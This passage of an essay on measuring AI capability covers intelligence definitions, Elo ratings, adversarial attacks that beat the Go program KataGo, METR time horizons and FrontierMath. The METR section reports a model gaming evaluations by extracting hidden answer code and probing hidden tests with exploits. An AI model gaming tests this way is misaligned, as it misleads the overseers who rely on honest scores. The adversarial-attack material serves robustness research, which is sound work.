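Nobody is likely to measure this human baseline directly. At $100,000 a year each, 20,000 experts would cost $20 billion for one problem, and they would have to avoid everything invented since 2010. Testing an ASI on problems that a whole field has failed to solve for decades would be cheaper, but this would cover only the hardest tasks, and an ASI has to outperform the experts on nearly all tasks.

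Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which a system would meet if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. Testers could at least attempt this comparison without recreating the conditions of 2010. The slow system would probably fail, because people could take over its routine work and free it for the hard problems. The researchers preferred their other definition, partly because human obsolescence could be much harder to meet. People might keep adding something useful for a long time, especially if they can use AI themselves.

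Genewein and colleagues place a system that performs at expert level across a broad range of tasks somewhere in the wide gap between median human level and the level of tens of thousands of experts. They don't give it a grade because they don't need finer distinctions to discuss how AI might get from one milestone to the other, but someone who wanted to track progress would need them.

### Intelligence without a human standard

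The last milestone, universal AI, comes from a measure that makes no reference to people. Two of Genewein's co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had published it almost two decades earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute scale because an IQ only compares someone with other people, and some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they score it like this:

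$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent. It chooses each action based on everything it has observed, done and received as a reward so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, sees the result, and wins the coins if it was right.
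- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one millionth.

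The score $\Upsilon$ is therefore a weighted sum of the agent's results in every environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

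The weights reward breadth. Suppose three environments take 2, 3 and 6 bits to describe, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.016. A mediocre generalist that earns 0.5 in the simplest, 0.4 in the next and nothing in the third scores 0.175. Legg and Hutter similarly rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue gets almost nothing outside chess and the basic program can learn a little almost anywhere.

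No computer can calculate this score exactly, because no general method can find $K$. Suppose someone has a 40-bit program that describes an environment and wants to know whether a shorter one exists. They can run all the shorter programs, but some will keep running, and no general method can determine whether those will ever stop. A 30-bit program that has been running for a year might finish tomorrow with the same description, which would make the environment's weight 1,024 times larger than they had thought.

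Researchers can still approximate the score. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random programs that describe environments, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, notes that working approximations exist. These approximations cover only a finite sample of environments, so the results depend partly on which environments are chosen.

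### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching to another machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. But the weights depend exponentially on complexity, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

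The choice of reference machine can give Deep Blue a high score. Suppose the machine interprets the one-bit program "0" as a game of chess against an opponent that Deep Blue always beats, and requires ten extra bits at the start of every other program. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have a weight of at most 1/1,024. Deep Blue scores at least 0.5, while the basic learner scores less than 0.001 plus whatever it wins at chess. Bennett points out that, more generally, the right choice of machine can make any software agent optimal on this measure.

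Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which agent ranks higher. They suggest allowing only simple machines, which would exclude the chess machine, and they expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But they hadn't found an elegant way to pick a single simplest machine. So their measure reduces but doesn't eliminate the problem Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised about weighting abilities.

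AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to those that fit its observations, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build it, because it would have to calculate $K$. Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but that AIXI must eventually win as the set gets broader.

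The fast system gets the same score on this measure as a specialist at normal speed, because the agent and the environment take turns and the environment waits for the agent to act. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out computing efficiency. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. An agent does score higher if it learns from fewer observations, which is a different kind of speed.

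The score doesn't penalise slowness, and the slow system would outscore the fast one if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But an environment that takes 100 bits to describe adds less than $10^{-30}$ to the score, so solving a very complex problem that no one else can solve may barely raise a system's score unless the same ability helps in simpler environments or in a huge number of complex ones.

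Legg and Hutter's scale also has no known human level. They suspect that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing what human senses take in. Without a human score, $\Upsilon$ can rank agents but can't show that an agent is above human level. Genewein and colleagues use $\Upsilon$ only as a conceptual guide, to support their claim that intelligence can increase continuously up to a limit. They define AGI and ASI by comparison with humans.

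### Superhuman adaptability

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026), which Yann LeCun co-wrote, rejects generality as the goal. It argues that people aren't general either. Evolution made them good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and they overlook the rest because they can't perceive their blind spots. People are bad at echolocation, for example, and even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is only good at chess compared with other humans.

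Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk said an earlier version of this argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both claims can be true, and neither affects a scale like DeepMind's much, because "a wide range of tasks" doesn't have to mean every possible task.

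Their practical argument is that specialized systems do better when resources are limited. A model that learns many tasks at once can get worse at some of them because they share its limited capacity. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on protein structures. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem, and conclude that Legg and Hutter's definition sets an infeasible goal. This objection seems weak. The theorem applies when all possible problems are weighted equally, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple environments much more weight. Legg and Hutter's formula also gives every agent a score without requiring it to do well everywhere.

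Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. It doesn't need all these skills at once. A system that trained a new specialist for each job could qualify, so in practice the difference from AGI is smaller than the paper's title suggests. DeepMind's levels also count learning new tasks, though as one ability among several.

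They would measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills. This has an advantage over percentiles, because learning times can keep falling after a system outperforms every human. But they don't provide a test. Testers could write tasks that no system has practised, set a target for each task, give every system the same training material, and record how long each takes to reach the target. ARC-AGI-3 does something similar on a small scale by counting the actions a player needs to win an unfamiliar game. An average time would be undefined if a system never learned one of the tasks, so it would be better to report the share of tasks learned within an hour, a day and a month.

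The testers would also have to define "quickly." Suppose a human specialist needs 1,000 hours and 500 worked cases to learn a new trade. The fast system needs one hour and the same 500 cases. The slow system needs 2,000 hours but only 50 cases, and ends up better than any person. The fast system learns 2,000 times faster than the slow one if the testers count hours, but ten times slower if they count cases. Cases may matter more for rare diseases, where examples are scarce, and hours may matter more in an emergency.

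The definition and the metric can even favour different systems. Only the slow system does better work than humans, so only it can be an SAI, unless speed also counts as exceeding them. Yet it does worse on the proposed metric if testers measure speed in hours. A fixed target, such as beating the best human, would reduce the conflict, because the fast system would never reach it and its learning speed wouldn't matter. But that target brings back the human standard, which Goldfeder and colleagues want to stop using as the anchor for benchmarks.

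Tasks beyond human ability need a different kind of target. The paper requires these tasks to have "utility" but doesn't define the term, mentioning only economic value and agreement within society as possible meanings. Testers could grade some of these tasks by a physical quantity, such as how precisely a system locates an object by echo, and others by comparing systems with each other, as Elo ratings do for chess programs.

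## Chess and Go programs stronger than any person

Chess and Go programs have surpassed the best human players. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go players, in 2016. Programs have improved a great deal since then, and testers can estimate by how much from games between programs.

### Elo ratings

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, computed from results against rated opponents. The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo designed the system for people. The difference between two ratings predicts a player's average score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half:

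$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opponent}} - R_{\text{player}})/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. A lead of 1,200 gives 0.999.

With leads this large, results against people are a poor measure of how strong a program is. Suppose program A leads the best person by 800 points and program B leads by 1,200. If there are no draws, A has a 37% chance of winning 100 games in a row against that person, and B has a 90% chance, so either could plausibly win all 100. But B should score about 0.91 points per game against A, and a few dozen games between them would make the difference obvious.

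The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this record supports a win rate of at least 83%, which corresponds to a lead of about 280 Elo points. The record sets no upper limit on the lead.

### Separate pools

Ratings predict results only through the difference between two players' scores, so adding 1,000 points to everyone on a list wouldn't change any prediction. If two groups never play each other, their ratings have no shared starting point and can't be compared directly. The international chess federation, FIDE (2026), bases its ratings on tournaments between people, while the testers who run the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) play programs against each other. A program with 4,000 points on a CCRL list therefore isn't necessarily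 1,200 points stronger than a grandmaster with a FIDE rating of 2,800.

Even lists for programs differ from one another. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives these ratings for two variants of chess that shuffle the starting positions of the pieces:

| Program | Fischer Random | Chess324 |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 4,101 | 3,822 |
| Stockfish 18 | 4,093 | 3,829 |
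| PlentyChess 8.0.0 | 4,076 | 3,809 |
| Berserk 14 | 4,040 | 3,764 |
| Dragon 3.3 | 3,998 | 3,734 |

Every program's rating is roughly 270 points lower in Chess324, but the gaps between programs hardly change. Stockfish leads Dragon by 95 points on both lists, which gives it an expected score of about 0.63 against Dragon. In Fischer Random, the margins of error are 8 points for Reckless and 9 for Stockfish, which are too large to tell which program is stronger.

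Researchers can estimate a program's rating on the human scale through a chain of opponents. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), a version of Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing itself, scored 59% against a version of Stockfish that someone else had compared with people, which put Leela at around 3,050. But such estimates can be unreliable. Wang and colleagues rated one version of the Go program AlphaZero at 3,813, 3,419 or 3,174 on the human scale, depending on which opponents or assumptions they started from. The best human Go player was rated 3,845 at the time, so the program could be nearly level with him or only among the top 300 or so.

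### Draws, hardware and thinking time

Most chess games between top programs end in draws. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) reports that a January version of Stockfish won 8,937 of 27,000 games, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. It lost only 5% of its games, but its 64% score corresponds to a lead of just 100 rating points over its average opponent. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (Schröder, 2026), several other leading programs also drew about two thirds of their games. AlphaZero also scored 64% in its match against Stockfish in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

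Many players suspect that chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, ratings have a ceiling, because even a perfect player can win only when its opponent makes a mistake. A program that won 10% of its games and drew the rest would lead its opponents by only 35 rating points.

A rating also depends on the computer and the time limit. CCRL (2026) sets its Fischer Random games at the equivalent of 40 moves in two minutes on an Intel i7-4770K processor and doesn't let programs compute during their opponent's turn. Comparing Stockfish with Leela is harder, since Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela usually runs on a graphics card. A member of a computer chess forum suggested that no configuration was fair to both, and Schröder agreed.

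More thinking time can take the same program from below the best human players to far above them. The Go program KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that looks ahead. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that the strongest network of 2022 would rate about 2,738 points without search, the level of a weak professional. Their estimate rose to 3,063 with 8 visits, enough for the world's top 500, and to 4,500 with 512 visits, over 600 points above the best person. These estimates assume that ELF OpenGo would beat the best person at least 90% of the time, so the gaps between KataGo's ratings are more reliable than the comparisons with human players.

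### Comparing programs with perfect play

Perfect play from any chess position leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. For some positions that result is known, which provides a standard that doesn't depend on other players. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that ordinary chess programs find strong moves without guaranteeing that they are correct, whereas a tablebase contains the correct result for every position with few enough pieces. Programmers build tablebases by working backwards from finished games. According to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, free tablebases now cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

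Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to check Leela's play in positions with three and four pieces. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, added Stockfish and some five-piece positions. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Without search, Stockfish's network made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela's made mistakes in 1.32% and 1.07%.

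Some of these mistakes were basic. When White had a queen and a rook against a lone pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes came in positions where White was attacking the pawn, and people rarely miss the chance to take it. Both programs improved a lot with a search of just 400 positions, so the error rates describe their networks rather than the programs at full strength. But in *Chess AI* (2021), Leela missed a forced checkmate in a puzzle even after examining 60 million positions.

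Go has no tablebase for the full board, but an exact solver exists for specially built endgames. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) started matches from endgames that the side to move could win by half a point. With 500 visits, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the matches from one set of positions and in every match from an easier set. More search didn't reliably help. In one puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move after a short search but switched to a losing one after a longer search.

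Even in a simple game, strong play can fall far short of perfect play. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four, a solved game. Its moves matched an exact solver's best moves 78.5% of the time, but none of its 60 test games was free of mistakes. Giving it the solver's answers during training raised the match rate to 84.9%, still without a perfect game. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so some moves counted as mistakes may also have won, just more slowly. The program was also much smaller than the leading chess and Go programs, so its error rate is weak evidence of theirs.

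Perfect play is the highest possible grade, whereas "better than everyone" has no upper limit. But a program's distance from perfect play doesn't show how it compares with people. Professionals would have to play the same endgames before anyone could tell whether a score of 90.8% is superhuman.

### The player that beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program meant only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, not to be a stronger Go player overall. Like any other player, it could only place stones or pass. During training it had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's internal settings. It played repeatedly against KataGo instead of itself and learned from its own side of the games. The researchers started it against weak early versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger ones and gave them more search.

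The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They trained a second adversary against the protected version, and it found a deeper weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the passing rule, were:

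| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already far stronger than any person at 4,096 visits. Extra search makes it less vulnerable to the adversary but isn't a practical fix, because ten million visits can take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

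The adversary beats KataGo in 97.3% of games, yet it is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. No single Elo rating can predict both results. That win rate would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, which is hundreds of points above the best professional, so an amateur should have almost no chance against it. If its rating were low enough to explain its losses to amateurs, it should almost never beat KataGo.

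People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the adversary's method by studying its games. Playing online without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

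### Attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with these rings to start a small share of its practice games. The original adversary lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network with 32 visits. But after more training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of neural network, which processes the board by combining local patterns. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings.

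| Defence | New adversary's win rate, with 65,536 visits for the defender |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries still won by capturing rings. An adversary trained against a December 2023 network also found a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. That adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo had 512 visits.

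The defences had some effect. One new adversary beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. KataGo is also fairly easy to protect against a fixed attack, but the protection fails when the attacker can keep training, because KataGo doesn't seem to learn the general idea of a ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that always plays a copy of itself may never explore these positions. They suggest training against more varied opponents, or letting the program keep learning while someone attacks it.

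### Average strength and worst-case weakness

A rating reflects a player's average results against the opponents it has faced, much as Majumdar's measure of generality averages results over tasks. Worst-case performance is the player's expected score against whichever opponent does best against it.

Suppose KataGo scores 0.999 against ordinary opponents and 0.027 against the adversary. If one opponent in a thousand is the adversary, KataGo's average is still 0.998. If every opponent learns the adversary's strategy, the average could fall to 0.027 without any change in KataGo. The rating would not have predicted this drop, because few people, if any, played this way before 2022.

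KataGo is still superhuman in the ordinary sense that it beats the best people at normal Go. But DeepMind's Level 5, which includes Stockfish as an example, requires a system to outperform 100% of humans, so KataGo fails if even one person can beat it consistently. That standard is reasonable for a system that has to withstand people who want it to fail, though it may be harsh for a practice partner. It would help to publish separate results for ordinary opponents and for opponents trained to find weaknesses, along with how much computing power the attackers used.

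The comparison somewhat favors people, because KataGo was tested more thoroughly. The second adversary trained on about a million games against programs that didn't learn from their losses. A human champion couldn't play that many games and would learn from the losses, so people's worst-case performance is largely unknown. Still, amateurs can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, so thorough testing doesn't fully explain KataGo's weakness.

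Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But they had expected KataGo to be a hard target, because it was far above human level and Go already trains a player to deal with a hostile opponent. Researchers can also look for weaknesses without training an attacker. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), for example, tests whether Leela evaluates a position and its mirror image differently.

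### Why games are easier to grade

Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, and computers can play as many games as anyone wants at little cost. CCRL's Fischer Random list used 808,907 games by February 2026. A beginner can check which program won, even if no grandmaster understands the moves.

Most open-ended work lacks these features. If two systems each write a plan for reorganising a hospital, doctors and accountants may disagree about which is better. Once the hospital carries out one plan, it can't return to the same starting point to try the other. Judges could choose between pairs of plans, and a tester could turn their choices into Elo ratings. But those ratings would measure what the judges prefer, so a persuasive bad plan might win. As the systems improve, people may find it harder to tell which plan is better.

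Weaknesses are also harder to look for in a general-purpose system than in a Go program. KataGo's attackers could only place a stone or pass, and the final score showed whether an attack had worked. Someone attacking an AI office assistant can send it any text or file, including a false invoice, and the damage might not appear for months. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended uses than in Go.

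## Long tasks and research mathematics at the limit of the tests

By late 2026, the best general-purpose AI models had solved nearly everything in several of the hardest collections of test tasks. Those tests had reached their ceiling, meaning that a stronger system could hardly score any higher. Testers can always play a strong chess program against another strong one, but to test general-purpose AI they need tasks that someone has written and someone can mark.

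### How METR times a model

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, grades models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, and estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

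Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. One way to write the curve is:

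$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. For a hypothetical agent with a horizon of eight hours and $\beta = 1$, the curve predicts 80% success on two-hour tasks and 20% on 32-hour tasks.

Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for eight hours. Its chance of success also varies between eight-hour tasks, instead of being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

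METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take professionals, but it doesn't show what share of those professionals an agent beats. The professionals also lack the background knowledge an employee would have, so METR thinks it probably overestimates how long the tasks take an expert. An eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project.

Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes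 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon ranks models, but a doubling in one part of the scale can represent much more progress than a doubling elsewhere.

### Where the tasks run out

METR can locate the 50% point only if the agent fails some tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and a METR staff member called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours", and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

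In a January update, METR (2026) counted only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had measured human times for just five of them. With so few long tasks, a single extra success can change the estimated horizon substantially. As a simplified example, suppose all 31 tasks took exactly eight hours and $\beta$, the steepness of the curve, were 1. An agent that solved 28 would have a horizon of about 75 hours. Solving 29 would raise it to 116 hours, and solving 30 would raise it to 240. The estimate is just as sensitive to $\beta$. A 90% success rate on eight-hour tasks implies a horizon of 72 hours if $\beta$ is 1, but 35 hours if it is 1.5 and 150 hours if it is 0.75. If an agent rarely fails, its results provide little evidence about which value is right.

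OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed another problem. In June, METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. Its horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

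| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The longest interval runs to more than five working years. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. Its usual rule makes sense for an employer, who wants the work done as specified. But it could mislead someone worried about dangerous abilities, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, and finding the exploit also took skill. METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

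METR has since extended the tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about one work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

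The update also includes tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The staff could presumably recognise a useful evaluation because they still design better ones than the models do. If a model overtook them, they might give a useful design a low mark because they didn't understand it.

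Models are also nearing the limit of other time-horizon tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how well models do without first writing out their reasoning. Astra solved so many of the tasks that the paper can only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. The researchers' earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

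### Clean tasks and messy work

A company can't necessarily hand a week of its work to an agent with a horizon of one work week. In a follow-up to its September report on research agents, OpenAI estimated that by October the agents could complete 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The October rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. These rates would put the 50% point at a few hours at most, less than a tenth of a 40-hour week.

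Part of the difference comes from the tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite pass mark. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and also when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of the tasks penalize mistakes, none involve other agents, and the sample of people who set the human times is very small and biased. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers.

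That goes too far, because doing week-long programming tasks is a real ability, and a model that could manage only a few minutes of such work would be poorly suited to a programmer's job. But Witkin is right that the number doesn't carry over to other work. It doesn't even carry over well between jobs at OpenAI, whose agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. A separate horizon for each kind of work would be more useful than one for a whole laboratory.

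METR's scale rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, so it can't rate a problem that nobody has solved, and adding more tasks would not change that. Mathematics has many such problems, and a correct solution to one counts even if nobody knows how long it should have taken.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs a set of mathematics tests called FrontierMath. It describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The problems are unpublished, so models can't have memorised the answers, but the mathematicians who wrote them know the solutions.

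When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, it had 50 problems, and the best model scored about 5%, or two or three problems. In June 2026, Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 problems. The correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong official answers also limit the score a system can earn by solving problems correctly. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, a system that solves every problem correctly scores 90%, and a higher score would be suspicious.

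Astra scored 97.6% in September, equivalent to about 42 of the 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The hardest tier had been nearly impossible 14 months earlier and was now almost no use for comparing the best models.

A saturated test is still useful for identifying weaker models. Any future model that scores 60% on Tier 4 is worse than Astra at this kind of problem. But two models that score 98% could differ enormously in ability, just as two chess programs can when both win every game against people.

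### Open problems as a test

Epoch's next test uses problems whose answers nobody knew. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures connected with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, picked the most interesting and difficult from 652 that were still open in August 2026. Each solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

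Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) allows a model one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The model has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

Epoch first tested five models on the Erdős set. Astra scored 3%, solving two of 68 conjectures. The standard error on that score is about two percentage points, so a rival that solved one or four might be just as good. The set couldn't separate the best models at first because they solved almost none of it, whereas Tier 4 can't separate them because they solve nearly all of it.

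By October 29, 17 of the 68 problems had nonetheless been solved. Many of these solutions came from a single large release of proofs by OpenAI, and they don't count toward any model's score. Epoch lists its own attempts with bigger budgets separately. A fixed budget makes the comparison between models fair, but the 3% describes what Astra does for $300, not the limit of what AI can prove.

The score also depends on writing the proof in Lean, which Epoch AI acknowledges is an extra burden. A model could find a correct proof, run out of money while translating it, and get no credit.

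How problems are counted matters here as much as it did for DeepMind's levels. The 68 conjectures cover 65 problems, partly because one problem appears three times. That problem is to find how many colours are needed to paint a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Epoch made a separate conjecture for each candidate answer. A model that proved one of these conjectures would have refuted the other two, although it would have to find the argument again in each attempt. It could therefore score 4.4% from a single discovery, more than Astra's whole score.

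Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the conjectures may be unprovable from the permitted axioms. The test also becomes less useful as people and machines publish solutions that later models can learn from. Epoch plans to remove the solved conjectures when it tests those models, which will leave a smaller and probably harder set.

### An index without people

Since tests keep reaching their ceilings, comparing an old model with a new one requires some way to link them. Epoch's Capabilities Index does this by combining many benchmarks. It assumes that every model has a capability $C$ and every benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $\alpha$, and finds the values that best fit the published scores:

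$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as other models connect them. In Epoch's tables, GPT-4 has 125.8 points, GPT-5 has 150 and Astra has 167.

These points have no direct meaning in human terms. Only the product $\alpha(C - D)$ affects a predicted score, so Epoch could subtract 100 from every capability and every difficulty without changing any prediction. Because the zero point is arbitrary, one can't say that Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5. Epoch could also double every capability and difficulty and halve every $\alpha$, which would leave the predictions unchanged but increase Astra's lead over GPT-5 from 17 points to 34.

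How much the lead raises a score depends on the benchmark. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and $\alpha = 0.1$, a model with 150 points scores 50% and one with 167 scores about 85%. If the difficulty is 120, the same two models score about 95% and 99%. The index resembles Elo ratings, except that an Elo difference corresponds to a fixed expected result in a game.

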